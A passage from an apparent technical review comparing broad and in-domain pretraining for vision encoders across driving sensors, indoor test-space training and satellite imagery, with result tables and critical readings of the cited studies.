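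The in-domain model that started from ViT weights nearly matched MultiMAE in clear weather (69.43 against 70.41), but it lost 8.3 points in dense fog, while MultiMAE lost only 3.5. Averaged over three seeds, the losses were 6.3 and 2.9 points. MultiMAE therefore has effective robustness here, beyond what its clear-weather score would predict. Pretraining on the driving collection didn't provide the same protection, even though the collection was designed to include fog and heavy rain.

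The training objective probably doesn't explain the difference, since both models learned to reconstruct depth and segmentation maps. MultiMAE's photographs cover more subjects and it processed more examples, and either could matter. But MultiMAE isn't robust to everything. When Bachmann and colleagues tested it on artificially corrupted photographs, its error was 49.1, lower than MAE's 51.6 but higher than DINO's 45.5.

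Adding a sensor can also make detection worse. In dense fog, all six models did worse with colour and depth than with colour alone. The depth maps come from a pair of colour cameras, so fog degrades both inputs. Near-infrared helped all six, partly because Bijelic and colleagues used a camera that fires a laser flash and opens its shutter after a delay, which excludes much of the light that nearby droplets scatter back.

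### Event and thermal cameras

MultiMAE had no event data in pretraining, while the driving collection had 170,000 event images. Some of these came from DSEC, which Montello and colleagues also used for testing, but they excluded its test set from pretraining. Segmentation scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes.

| Starting weights | Events: segmentation | Events: detection | Colour + events + depth: segmentation | Colour + events + depth: detection |
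|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 42.79 | 28.20 | 33.74 | 44.58 |
| MAE | 43.46 | 33.89 | 36.55 | 52.07 |
| DINO | 43.49 | 32.30 | 41.94 | 47.37 |
| MultiMAE | 50.05 | 36.88 | 63.92 | 53.21 |
| In-domain, from ViT | 48.88 | 30.25 | 63.13 | 51.02 |
| In-domain, from MultiMAE | 52.22 | 36.15 | 66.22 | 55.07 |

Pretraining on real event data raised MultiMAE's segmentation score by about 2 points and lowered its detection score by 0.7, a small benefit for a sensor so different from a camera.

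Montello and colleagues write that in-domain training from ViT weights beats MAE and DINO "across the board", but their detection results contradict this. In-domain training made up for weaker starting weights in segmentation but not in detection. With events alone, it scored 30.25 at detection, below MAE's 33.89 and DINO's 32.30. MAE also beat it at detection whenever events were combined with colour, depth or both.

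The three-sensor columns show a clearer benefit from multimodal pretraining. With colour alone, ViT, MAE and DINO scored about 54 to 56 on segmentation. Adding events and depth lowered all three scores by 12 to 21 points, while MultiMAE's rose slightly, from 62.6 to 63.9. The extra tokens can apparently disrupt an encoder that has never processed two modalities together. In detection, however, the extra sensors improved every model.

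Results with thermal images were similar. For detecting people at night from thermal images alone, MAE scored 60.5, MultiMAE 60.3 and the better in-domain model 59.5, even though the driving collection has 461,000 thermal images. When colour images were added to the same test, MultiMAE still led the in-domain model, 60.7 to 59.3. In-domain training did help with segmentation from the two sensors together. On the FMB dataset, adding thermal images lowered MultiMAE's score from 53.6 to 50.5 but raised the in-domain model's from 53.1 to 54.7.

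MAE's good thermal result seems to conflict with the argument in *AnyThermal* (Maheshwari, Karhade and colleagues, 2026) that encoders pretrained only on colour images miss cues specific to thermal images. Maheshwari and colleagues trained a copy of DINOv2 on paired colour and thermal images from city, indoor, aerial and off-road settings, so that its representation of a thermal image matched the original's representation of the colour image. The findings may differ because Maheshwari and colleagues froze their encoder for segmentation and depth estimation, while Montello and colleagues fine-tuned theirs, and a colour encoder can learn thermal cues during fine-tuning.

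With colour images alone, the effect of in-domain training depended on the dataset. Starting from MultiMAE weights, it raised the segmentation score on DSEC from 62.6 to 64.3 and the detection score on KITTI, another driving dataset, from 37.9 to 38.9. On Cityscapes, a standard segmentation test, it lowered the score from 70.3 to 66.7 starting from ViT weights and from 73.9 to 70.8 starting from MultiMAE weights, even though the driving collection includes almost 100,000 image crops from Cityscapes. Scores from both starting points also fell slightly on the driving dataset BDD100K. Learning four kinds of sensor may have left less capacity for colour, although that wouldn't explain the gains on DSEC and KITTI, and the study has no colour-only driving model to test this.

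### Lidar and radar

Neither MultiMAE's pretraining data nor the driving collection included lidar or radar. Montello and colleagues projected the lidar points onto the camera's image plane, which gives a depth map with most of the pixels missing. In clear weather with lidar alone, ViT, MAE and DINO scored 33 to 34, MultiMAE scored 39.4 and the in-domain models scored about 40. Pretraining on depth maps probably helped, since the projected lidar data look similar.

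No model scored above 0.8 out of 100 with radar alone. This radar measures only horizontal direction, so the software copies each reading up the full height of the image. *Forging Spatial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of pretraining for autonomous systems, describes radar points as scarce and noisy, and says researchers usually train radar encoders by aligning them with richer sensors such as lidar. Pretrained weights seem to transfer to a new sensor when engineers can make its data resemble a modality the encoder already handles.

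### Where the gains come from

MultiMAE may owe part of its lead to the networks that made its maps. The segmentation network was trained on COCO, a set of photographs in which people outlined objects by hand, including cars, bicycles and pedestrians. MultiMAE therefore learned indirectly from human labels for the objects in the driving tasks, while MAE and DINO did not.

An ablation by Bachmann and colleagues suggests how much this matters. On segmentation of indoor scenes, a masked autoencoder with a similarly small decoder scored 44.0. Adding depth maps raised the score to 45.8, adding segmentation maps raised it to 51.6, and adding both, as MultiMAE does, raised it to 50.6. A network trained to predict both maps from the unmasked photograph alone scored 48.6. By this measure, training on the other networks' labels was enough to get 4.6 points of MultiMAE's 6.6-point gain.

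The driving experiments support the same conclusion. In the shortened runs of Montello and colleagues, a model that started from random weights and was pretrained on driving data scored 35.8 on the four-sensor detection task. Adding segmentation maps to its pretraining raised the score to 38.5. Starting from ViT weights instead gave 38.6, and starting from MultiMAE weights gave 39.0, so adding the maps helped about as much as starting from pretrained weights. A direct test would be to train a network only to predict MultiMAE's maps and then fine-tune it on the driving tasks.

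The comparison between MultiMAE and the best in-domain model has a different problem, because the in-domain model trained on more examples. MultiMAE made 1,600 passes over its photographs, or about 2.0 billion examples. The in-domain model started from MultiMAE's trained weights and made another 1,600 passes over 737,000 driving scenes, adding 1.2 billion examples. Some of its one- or two-point lead could come from this extra training. The missing control is a MultiMAE model trained on photographs for another 1.2 billion examples.

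In-domain weights improved faster than MultiMAE in the first steps of fine-tuning, but MultiMAE then closed most of the gap. The early advantage could matter to a team that can only do a short fine-tuning run.

### When a sensor fails

Montello and colleagues also simulated sensor failure in models fine-tuned on colour, events and depth by replacing some of the inputs with black images. With only colour left, the better in-domain model scored 59.2 on segmentation, compared with 54.2 for MultiMAE and 33.7 for MAE.

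Losing colour was far worse. The team's claim that its in-domain model degrades the least when only depth or only events remain is true of detection but not of segmentation. In segmentation, the model scored 5.3 with events alone, against MultiMAE's 21.3, and 5.7 with depth alone, against MAE's 9.7. The same in-domain weights had reached 52.2 when the team fine-tuned them on events alone, so the pretrained encoder can use event data. Fine-tuning with every sensor present probably taught the model to rely on colour.

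### Several makes of lidar

None of these experiments isolates the effect of device variety, because the sensors also differ in modality. *LightLoc++* (2026) comes closer, with a system that estimates a car's position from a lidar scan. It pretrained the same encoder on different lidar datasets and froze it, then trained the remaining layers on scans from an Ouster lidar. It tested the system on three makes of lidar in the same streets. The table gives the average position error in metres.

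| Pretraining data | Ouster | Aeva | Velodyne |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (one type of lidar) | 0.97 | 40.31 | 186.27 |
| HeLiPR (Ouster and Aeva) | 0.69 | 1.40 | 34.20 |
| SULID (two Ouster models and a Hesai) | 0.72 | 2.46 | 3.18 |
| SULID, with matched scans | 0.71 | 2.29 | 1.94 |

All four encoders did well on the lidar used for the final training, so a test on that device alone would have hidden the differences. Pretraining on HeLiPR gave good results on the two makes it contains and poor ones on the third, much like the two-device microscope example. The test drives also come from HeLiPR, which may have helped it. Pretraining on SULID worked on both makes it lacks. SULID's three lidars scan the same street at the same moment, and the last row shows the result of also training the encoder to give matching points similar features on all three.

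The datasets also differ in size and in the streets they cover, so sensor variety alone can't explain the result. In another test, on drives with a lidar similar to the one in nuScenes, the nuScenes encoder had a smaller error than the HeLiPR encoder (0.83 versus 0.95 metres). *LightLoc++* concludes that sensor diversity alone is not sufficient.

Whether combining datasets helps also depends on the task. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UniFlow*, used labelled data from three lidar datasets to train models that estimate how each point in a scan is moving. On a truck dataset with lidars absent from training, these models had 30% lower error than earlier models trained on a single dataset. Mixing lidar datasets for object detection and segmentation had often made results worse. Li and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels are partly responsible. For example, nuScenes leaves the rider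 out of its definition of a bicycle, while the Waymo dataset includes the rider. Motion estimation doesn't depend on these definitions.

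## One place, many sensors: training only where the model will be used

The driving data varied in sensors, devices and streets at the same time, so it is hard to say which kind of breadth helped. Household devices allow a cleaner test, because the kinds of signal can vary while the place stays the same. A robot vacuum, for example, may only ever be used in one home, and its maker could pretrain a model on many kinds of signal recorded in that home alone.

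Singh, Garjani and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodality as Supervision*, built models this way and compared them with models pretrained on millions of web images. They call the approach test-space training, and the test space is the place where the model will work. They used three sets of indoor spaces:

- eight real scenes from ScanNet++, with 34,165 images from an iPhone and a DSLR camera;
- five scenes from Replica, a set of detailed 3D reconstructions of real rooms, with 84,889 rendered images;
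- five computer-generated houses from ProcTHOR, with 163,767 rendered images.

The main experiments pretrain one model on all the scenes in a set, so "one place" usually means five to eight of them.

### From a room to a trained model

The procedure has six steps:

1. A device moves through the test space and records colour images and depth.
2. Simple calculations add two more modalities. Surface normals, which give the direction each surface faces, come from the depth, and edge maps come from the colour images. Singh and colleagues call these four the sensory modalities.
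3. Networks that other teams had already trained process the colour images and add five more. CLIP and ImageBind supply their internal representations, SAM supplies the outlines of objects, ViTDet draws boxes around objects, and Mask2Former assigns a class to each pixel.
4. The model pretrains by predicting parts of these nine modalities from other parts.
5. The team fine-tunes the encoder on 20,000 to 40,000 labelled colour images from other rooms.
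6. They test it on new colour images from the test space.

Nobody has to label anything in the test space to train the model, and the finished model needs only a colour camera.

The pretraining method comes from Bachmann, Kar and colleagues (2024), in *4M-21*, who extended the idea behind MultiMAE to 21 modalities. A separate tokenizer for each modality turns its data into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much as language software splits a sentence into word fragments. At each step, the larger model receives 256 tokens drawn from all the modalities and has to predict 256 others. For each of those it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training minimises

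L = −Σ log p(correct token | visible tokens)

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens. A correct token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. For example, the model might see a few patches of depth and colour from a kitchen and have to predict the CLIP token for a hidden patch, which is easier if it can recognise a fridge from part of its outline. Every modality uses the same kind of loss, so there is no need to balance different losses as the driving models did.

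Training takes a lot of compute even when the dataset is narrow. The larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, or nearly a billion examples of 512 tokens each, so it processed each image thousands of times. This took about 12 hours on 64 high-end GPUs, and each new set of rooms requires another training run.

### Specialists against generalists

All models below are vision transformers of the same size class, except some of the task-specific ones. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same labelled images. The caption score measures agreement with reference captions.

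| Model | ScanNet++ segmentation | ProcTHOR segmentation | Replica segmentation | ScanNet++ detection | ProcTHOR detection | ProcTHOR captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 7.5 | 28.6 | 9.2 | 2.4 | 24.6 | 17.1 |
| CLIP | 23.2 | 48.7 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 38.5 | 18.4 |
| 4M-21 | 27.6 | 53.2 | 26.3 | 25.9 | 41.4 | 36.2 |
| DINOv2 | 30.6 | 54.5 | 26.7 | 23.7 | 40.3 | 14.7 |
| Task-specific model | 34.8 | 56.7 | 28.5 | 23.6 | 44.1 | 40.6 |
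| Test-space model | 34.5 | 60.9 | 32.9 | 31.5 | 49.4 | 34.3 |
| 4M-21, then test space | 36.4 | 60.6 | 34.5 | 35.8 | 51.3 | 39.9 |

The test-space model beat the best generalist by 4 to 8 points on segmentation and detection, although DINOv2 had learned from 142 million images. It was slightly behind 4M-21 on captions, a good result for a model pretrained without text. DINOv2 did worse on captions than a model with no pretraining, so its caption score may reflect the fine-tuning setup more than the representation. SAM, the task-specific segmentation model, narrowly beat the test-space model on ScanNet++ with a much larger network.

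A smaller version of the test-space model scored 31.4 on ScanNet++, still above DINOv2, and runs four times faster. The method also worked outside the standard datasets. Singh and colleagues trained a model on a 15-minute video of a meeting room, and it scored 59.1 on segmentation, compared with 54.6 for 4M-21.

The model in the last row of the table starts from 4M-21's weights and continues pretraining in the test space. It scores highest in every segmentation and detection column except ProcTHOR segmentation, where it is 0.3 points behind the test-space model. On captions it comes second to the task-specific model, with 39.9 against 40.6. As with the driving models, the best results mostly came from broad pretraining followed by in-domain pretraining, so the test-space model's lead over generalists is not a reason to discard broadly pretrained weights.

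### Separating the place from the modalities

Several models on ScanNet++ differ in only one or two respects, which gives a rough idea of where the gain comes from.

| Pretraining | Segmentation |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 |
| Masked reconstruction of colour images from the web | 13.7 |
| Masked reconstruction of colour images from the test space | 17.6 |
| Four sensory modalities from the test space | 28.7 |
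| DINOv2, on web images | 30.6 |
| All nine modalities from the test space | 34.5 |
| Full supervision with many labelled images | 62.0 |

With colour images alone, pretraining on data from the test space instead of the web added about 4 points. Including the other sensory modalities added 11 more, and including the outputs of pretrained networks added another 6. A control with no pretraining, but with all the modalities as input during fine-tuning and testing, scored only 7.8. The extra modalities therefore help by giving the encoder something to predict during pretraining, and supplying them only as inputs isn't enough.

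Training in the place of use mattered less for colour-only models in ProcTHOR. Singh and colleagues trained a model with DINOv2's objective on the five test houses, and it scored 55.1, slightly above the 53.7 of the version trained on 142 million web images.

The 11-point gain from sensory modalities also depends on where the labels come from. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned on about 20 labelled images from the test space. The sensory model then beat the colour-only model by less than 2 points, 39.8 to 38.0, while 4M-21 scored 45.8 and the full nine-modality model 51.3. Depth and surface normals may mainly help a model apply what it learned from labels in one room to another, since a chair's shape changes less between rooms than its colour does, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

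### Outside knowledge in the modalities

Without the five modalities produced by networks such as CLIP and SAM, the test-space model trailed DINOv2 on ScanNet++ by about 2 points on segmentation and by more on detection. Those networks had learned from large outside datasets, and predicting their outputs transfers some of that knowledge to the new model. An early abstract of *Multimodality as Supervision* described the method as working "without access to any external data". The published version says this description doesn't apply to the full model.

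Even the sensory model may rely partly on outside knowledge. Singh and colleagues describe depth as a sensor reading, but for one of their ScanNet++ experiments they list depth and surface normals among the modalities that networks produce. If a network estimated the depth in the main ScanNet++ experiment too, outside training data also contributed to the sensory model's result of 28.7.

The same experiment shows that the benefit of extra modalities depends on what the networks producing them have learned. A small model pretrained on colour images alone scored 18.8. Adding depth, surface normals, CLIP features and ImageBind features from trained networks raised its score to 28.0. Replacing those with the outputs of untrained networks, which transform the image arbitrarily, lowered the score to 13.1, worse than with colour alone.

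No single modality was essential. Adding SAM's outlines to colour images raised the score by 7.8 points, more than some other modalities did, but removing them from the full set lowered it by only 1.5, apparently because related modalities can replace each other. On ProcTHOR, removing Mask2Former's segmentation maps lowered the segmentation score from 60.9 to 59.4. Removing the maps, the boxes and SAM's outlines together lowered it to 55.4, less than a point above DINOv2. The detection score also fell, from 49.4 to 46.0, but stayed well above DINOv2's 40.3. Networks that had already learned to find objects therefore accounted for most of the segmentation advantage over DINOv2, but less than half of the detection advantage.

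The source of the networks' input images also matters. Singh and colleagues trained models on the outputs of one network at a time, using images from either the test houses or similar houses.

| Source network | Trained in test houses | Trained in similar houses | The source network itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 46.3 | 39.2 | 48.7 |
| DINOv2 | 54.3 | 47.1 | 54.5 |
| Mask2Former | 30.0 | 28.4 | 50.3 |

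Training on data from the test houses was better each time, by 7 points for CLIP and DINOv2. But none of these models beat the network it learned from, so the full model's score of 60.9 seems to depend on combining several networks.

### Adding images from elsewhere

The comparison with 4M-21 involves more than a difference in place. The two models share an architecture and many source networks, and Singh and colleagues treat them as nearly equivalent apart from the images. But 4M-21 also had to learn text, human poses and other modalities that the test-space model did not, and the test-space model's pretraining included unlabelled colour images from the rooms that supplied the fine-tuning labels.

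Those images made a large difference to the smaller model on ProcTHOR. It scored 50.2 with test-space images alone and 57.0 with some of the others mixed in, compared with 46.1 for a 4M-21 model of the same size. Without the extra images, its lead fell from about 11 points to about 4. A fairer comparison would continue 4M-21's pretraining on the same unlabelled images before fine-tuning it.

Drawing half of the training examples from the labelled rooms raised the smaller model's score further, to 61.0. These rooms came from 800 houses with different layouts and furniture, so a large share of outside data improved performance in the test space. The larger model's score stayed between 60.4 and 60.9 whatever the proportion. Singh and colleagues suggest the extra images help because they prepare the encoder for fine-tuning on those same rooms.

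Other outside houses did not help in this way. When the team kept the total number of images fixed and gradually replaced images of one test house with images of similar houses not used in fine-tuning, performance in the test house fell. Under the additive rule, each of these outside images was worth less than an in-domain one.

Another experiment kept the test-house data and added colour images from other houses, up to 3,000 houses in total. This helped when the model had only colour to learn from, but made little difference once it had many modalities. Increasing the number of modalities from one to nine helped more than adding houses. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that modalities can substitute for outside data. However, the larger sets of modalities include the network outputs, which carry knowledge that other networks learned from outside images, so part of the substitute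 still comes from outside data.

### Rooms the model has not seen

The test-space model's good scores come from rooms it was trained on. It has processed images of the same sofa and lamps from many angles, even if it had no labels for them. In one test, it had to match a colour image to its depth map among 5,000 candidates from the ProcTHOR houses. It ranked the correct map first 25% of the time, compared with 1% for 4M-21, which suggests that it had learned a lot about those particular rooms.

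Singh and colleagues pretrained one model on nine modalities in each of three similar-looking spaces, then tested all three models in every space. The models scored 42.1, 45.2 and 51.7 in their own spaces, but between 29.3 and 39.2 in the other two. Colour-only models also did better in their own spaces, but by only about 1 to 7 points. Using nine modalities did not make the models general, and the larger gaps suggest that rich data from one place may even make a model more specific to that place.

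Training on a variety of places had the opposite effect. When the experiment replaced images of one test house with images of similar houses, performance on 100 unseen houses rose with the number of houses used. All these houses came from the same generator, so the unseen houses differed only mildly from the training houses. The study doesn't compare a test-space model with DINOv2 or 4M-21 in a room that none of them has seen, where one would expect the generalists to have the advantage.

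The test-space model's score also dropped when the team changed the lighting and moved small objects in a familiar room, and it recovered only after further pretraining on new images of the room. Incomplete coverage also hurts performance. The team pretrained models on nested areas of 5, 11 and 20 square metres within a single room. Each beat 4M-21 when tested on the area it had covered, but did worse on a larger area. Below 5 square metres, specialising no longer worked, and pretraining on images from the labelled rooms alone gave better results.

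The number of other places needed to replace the right one seems to depend on the task. In ProcTHOR, pretraining on 3,000 similar houses still gave lower segmentation scores than pretraining on the test space itself. But *π0.5* (2025) reports that a model for controlling household robots, trained in 104 locations, worked about as well in new homes as one trained in those homes directly. Both models also learned from web data and from other kinds of robot, and both did much worse without these sources. Familiarity with a particular kitchen may matter less for putting a plate in a sink than for segmentation, because the robot doesn't need to know exactly which pixels belong to the sink.

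## Satellites: multi-sensor models against models trained on web photographs

An organisation that maps floods or crops has to keep up with a changing fleet of satellites. Old satellites retire and new ones carry different instruments, but most labelled images come from the old ones, as Tamazyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2025) point out in *GeoCrossBench*.

Some developers pretrain on images from as many satellites as they can, while others fine-tune a model pretrained on ordinary photographs. The photographs cover far more subjects than satellite images do, but they have only three colour channels and few were taken from directly above.

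### Why satellite data are uneven

An optical satellite records reflected sunlight in several bands, each covering a narrow range of wavelengths. Many of these bands lie outside visible light. Healthy leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly, for example, so a near-infrared band helps tell crops from bare soil.

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. The strength of an echo depends on the surface's roughness, wetness and shape, and has little to do with its colour. Calm water looks almost black in radar images because it reflects the pulse away from the satellite.

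The sources below also vary in resolution. Each supplied training images for one of three multi-sensor models: Panopticon (Waldmann, Shah and colleagues, *Panopticon*, 2025), Copernicus-FM (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, *Towards a Unified Copernicus Foundation Model for Earth Vision*, 2025) and Clay (Sánchez-Andrade Nuño, Mohanty and colleagues, *Clay v1.5*, 2026).

| Source | What it records | Channels | Ground covered by one pixel |
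|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial photographs of New Zealand | Colour | 3 | 0.5 m |
| Sentinel-2 | Visible and infrared light | 13 | 10 m |
| Sentinel-1 | Radar | 2 | 10 m |
| EnMAP | Visible and infrared light | 202 | 30 m |
| Sentinel-3 | Visible and infrared light | 21 | 300 m |
| MODIS | Visible and infrared light | 7 | 500 m |
| Sentinel-5P | Gases such as ozone | 1 per gas | 1 km |

Clay cuts every image into patches 8 pixels wide. In the New Zealand photographs a patch is 4 metres across, about the length of a car, while in a MODIS image it is 4 kilometres across and could contain a small town.

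### Accepting any set of bands

The input layer of an ordinary vision transformer has one set of learned weights for each channel. If x_c stands for the pixels of a patch in channel c, the layer computes

token = Σ W_c × x_c

where the sum runs over the channels. A model pretrained on photographs has weights for red, green and blue, and nothing for a fourth band.

DOFA, which Zhitong Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the fixed weights W_c with weights W(λ_c) that a small network generates from the band's central wavelength λ_c. Copernicus-FM extends this design, and its input layer works as follows:

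1. It encodes the wavelength as a list of sines and cosines, cos(2πλ/ω) and sin(2πλ/ω), for many values of ω from very small to very large. Similar wavelengths get similar lists. It encodes the width of the band in the same way and adds the two lists together.
2. A small network turns each band's list into a set of weights.
3. The layer multiplies each band's pixels by that band's weights and adds up the results to make the token.

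Pretraining adjusts the network that generates the weights. If one satellite's red band is centred at 665 nanometres and another's at 655, the two bands get nearly the same weights, even if only one of the satellites was in the pretraining data.

Radar doesn't fit this scheme well, since its wavelength is several centimetres. Clay assigns the two Sentinel-1 channels made-up wavelengths of 3.5 and 4.0 micrometres, as if they were infrared bands. Copernicus-FM also accepts data with no wavelength, such as ozone levels and ground elevation. For these, a language model converts the variable's name into a list of numbers, and a second network generates the weights from those numbers.

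Panopticon instead uses attention to combine channels. One shared layer turns each channel's patch into a token and adds an encoding of the channel's wavelength or, for radar, of the satellite's direction of travel and the orientation of the waves. An attention step then takes a weighted average over the channels to produce one token per patch. The encoder's sequence is therefore the same length for 3 bands as for 200, whereas in the multi-channel attention used for microscope images it grows with the number of channels.

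A flexible input layer lets a model process images from any sensor, but it doesn't ensure that two sensors give similar representations of the same place. That depends on the training objective. DOFA, Copernicus-FM and Clay learn mainly by masked reconstruction, which can reward an encoder for keeping sensor-specific features. Panopticon learns by self-distillation, treating images of one place from different sensors as matching views. The student network might get three Sentinel-2 bands of a farm while the teacher network gets a radar image of it. Both networks also receive random subsets of the bands, so the student can't rely on any single band being present.

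All three of these newer models build on DINOv2, which was trained on ordinary photographs. Panopticon started from DINOv2's weights, and Copernicus-FM and Clay were trained partly to match its output. Comparing them with DINOv2 is therefore closer to testing the effect of adding satellite data to a photograph model than of replacing photographs with satellite data.

### GeoCrossBench

Tamazyan and colleagues tested how well models cope when the bands change after fine-tuning. They combined ten datasets: four for classifying scenes, four for segmentation and two for detecting changes between images taken at different times. Every location has ten Sentinel-2 bands and two Sentinel-1 radar channels. The benchmark has three settings:

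- **Matching bands.** Fine-tuning and testing use the same bands, either the three colours or all ten optical bands.
- **Unseen bands.** Fine-tuning uses optical bands, and testing uses only radar or only three infrared bands that were absent from fine-tuning.
- **Added bands.** Testing uses the fine-tuning bands plus new ones, either near-infrared added to colour or radar added to the ten optical bands.

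They compared eight satellite models, five general models and their own satellite model, χViT, all with fewer than 100 million parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model in full, and for the other they froze the encoder and trained a new output layer or decoder. They tuned every combination of dataset, model, training bands and version separately, trying 8 settings for classification and 24 for the other tasks. Careful tuning matters because a badly tuned baseline can make a new model look better than it is. The experiments took 11,900 GPU-hours.

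The scores below average accuracy or a similar measure over the ten datasets. The encoder is fine-tuned unless the row says otherwise.

| Model | Pretraining data | Matching bands | Unseen bands | Added bands | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs (ImageNet) | 59.00 | 20.61 | 56.19 | 45.27 |
| Panopticon | Many satellite sensors | 60.02 | 21.08 | 54.27 | 45.12 |
| χViT | Satellite and aerial images | 57.49 | 22.59 | 54.83 | 44.97 |
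| Panopticon, frozen | Many satellite sensors | 59.42 | 22.75 | 50.92 | 44.36 |
| DINOv2 | Web photographs | 60.99 | 19.28 | 51.81 | 44.03 |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs (ImageNet) | 59.49 | 17.75 | 54.25 | 43.83 |
| DOFA | Many satellite sensors | 61.30 | 13.16 | 50.15 | 41.54 |

DOFA scores highest on matching bands, frozen Panopticon on unseen bands, and ViT-B on added bands and overall. The overall ranking of the first six rows could be due to chance, since a statistical test that resampled the datasets and training runs showed no reliable difference between any two of them. χViT has a small advantage over the others because its pretraining data included nearly all the test images from one dataset, but without their labels.

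With matching bands, pretraining on satellites hardly mattered. DINOv2 came within 0.4 points of DOFA, even though its pretraining included only colour images.

Every model's score fell sharply on unseen bands. On EuroSAT, a dataset with ten kinds of land use, frozen Panopticon fell from 96.1% accuracy to 37.8%, ViT-B from 97.4% to 27.3%, and DOFA from 97.2% to 12.1%, where guessing would give about 10%. The averages in the table overstate how well the models did. On a dataset where the only task is to tell whether an image shows a brick kiln, DOFA scored 66.37% in every run, as if it gave the same answer for every image. That dataset alone accounts for about half of DOFA's average of 13.16.

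The way the team adapted the inputs is part of the explanation. In the general models, the encoder gets no information about which band it is receiving. When a model fine-tuned on colour received radar images, the software put the two radar channels in the first two colour slots and filled the third with zeros, so the radar data passed through weights meant for colour. When a test image had more bands than the model had slots, the software added slots and gave each one the average of the existing weights. The team made these changes without further training.

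DOFA, Panopticon and χViT do receive information about each band, but their scores still dropped. DOFA scored lowest of all the models on the three infrared bands (12.47), even though it derives its input weights from their wavelengths. Wavelength information helps a model process a band's pixels, but a classifier trained on colour images still depends on the representations that colour images produce.

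Another experiment supports this explanation. On a dataset with 17 types of urban and natural land, classifiers trained on the encoders' representations of optical images scored close to chance (5.88%) on radar images. Classifiers trained on labelled radar images instead reached about 35% with Panopticon, χViT and another radar-optical model, CROMA. The encoders had kept useful information from the radar images, but in a different form from the optical information. Even a modest number of labels from the new sensor may therefore help more than a better choice of pretrained model.

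Every model also scored lower on average when it used the extra bands than when it ignored them. ViT-B scored 57.6 with colour alone and 54.0 with near-infrared added.

Fine-tuning the encoder raised every model's score when the test images had the same bands as the training images, or those bands plus others. When the test images had only unseen bands, five of the fourteen models scored higher with the encoder frozen. Tamazyan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made these models forget what they had learned about bands not used in fine-tuning.

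They also made a "colour-blind" version of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, by giving every channel the same input weights. On the 17-class dataset, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 54.3% on colour images but rose from 11.0% to 17.3% on the three infrared bands. Shapes and textures carry over between bands better than colours do. The infrared gain didn't hold on a flood dataset, where the colour-blind model did much better on radar but worse on infrared.

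### Changing only the pretraining images

The models in GeoCrossBench differ in method as well as data. In *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?*, Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on GeoCrossBench, pretrained two models with the same method, iBOT. It is a self-distillation method that also hides some patches from the student. One model learned from the photographs in ImageNet, and the other from about 2.1 million tiles of MillionAID, a collection of colour images from various satellites.

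The team then measured robustness to low resolution. People usually label sharp images, but a model in use may receive blurrier ones. For change detection, the team fine-tuned each model on pairs of sharp images, then blurred the second image of each test pair by a factor of 2, 4 or 8. The last column below summarises the scores as the area under a curve, which weights sharp and slightly blurred images most heavily. LEVIR-CD tests the detection of new buildings, CDD the detection of changes between seasons, and UC Merced the classification of aerial scenes.

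| Test | Pretraining images | Sharp | 2× blur | 4× blur | 8× blur | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEVIR-CD | Photographs | 90.7 | 87.6 | 40.2 | 2.0 | 63.3 |
| LEVIR-CD | Satellite | 90.6 | 87.6 | 50.4 | 2.0 | 65.2 |
| CDD | Photographs | 97.3 | 96.6 | 89.7 | 76.9 | 87.0 |
| CDD | Satellite | 97.4 | 96.8 | 91.4 | 79.2 | 87.7 |
| UC Merced, linear probe | Photographs | 98.0 | 97.9 | 91.8 | 61.4 | 86.1 |
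| UC Merced, linear probe | Satellite | 99.5 | 99.2 | 75.7 | 31.3 | 80.2 |

On change detection, satellite pretraining gained 1.9 points on one dataset and 0.7 on the other. The first gain is well within random variation, since scores at 4× blur had standard deviations of 12 and 15 points across runs.

The result is clearer in the linear probe on UC Merced, where the satellite model was better than the model trained on photographs on sharp images and much worse on blurred ones. The same happened on RESISC45, another scene dataset, where the satellite model scored 94.6 against the photograph model's 91.7 on sharp images, but 25.1 against 40.2 at 8× blur. In-domain pretraining helped under the conditions it covered, but the photograph model was more robust to blur. After fine-tuning, the two models were about equal on RESISC45, but the photograph model kept its lead on blurred UC Merced images.

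A simple change to fine-tuning affected scores far more than the pretraining data did. When Vanyan and colleagues randomly blurred some of the fine-tuning images, the satellite model's summary score on LEVIR-CD rose from 65.2 to 83.9, and its score at 8× blur rose from 2.0 to 87.7. A version whose pretraining had not varied the scale of the images still reached 82.4. The test used the same blurring, which favoured this approach, but a team that knows which distortions to expect can add them to its own fine-tuning images.

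### DINOv3's satellite version

*DINOv3* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison at a much larger scale. Researchers pretrained a model with 7 billion parameters on web images and another on 493 million colour satellite images from the company Maxar, using the same settings except for the length of training and the scaling of pixel values. The satellite set is large, but its images all come from one source and have the same resolution, 0.6 metres.

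With frozen encoders and colour input, the web model scored higher than the satellite model on five of the six classification tasks in GEO-Bench, a standard set of satellite tests. On EuroSAT, it scored 97.0 to the satellite model's 94.8. The satellite model was better at estimating the height of forest canopies. It seems to have learned fine local detail that helps measure trees at a familiar resolution but is less useful for recognising land types in images from other satellites.

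The smaller versions show the same pattern, with a larger gap. *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (2026) traced part of the gap to how testers read out the representation. A vision transformer usually has a summary token for the whole image, and the satellite model's summary token describes scenes poorly. Averaging the model's patch tokens instead raised its linear-probe accuracy on UC Merced from 72.7% to 84.9%. The satellite model still trailed the web model by 10.6 points there and by 6.2 on RSICD, another scene dataset.

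Results for image retrieval are similar. In *Rethinking Electro-Optical Vision Foundation Models for Remote Sensing Retrieval*, Park, Seo and Choi (2026) tested whether a model's representation of one satellite image could be used to find others of the same category. They tested satellite models after pretraining on the same dataset as the test, and again after pretraining on other satellite datasets. The scores combine the share of retrieved images that are correct with the share of all correct images that the search finds.

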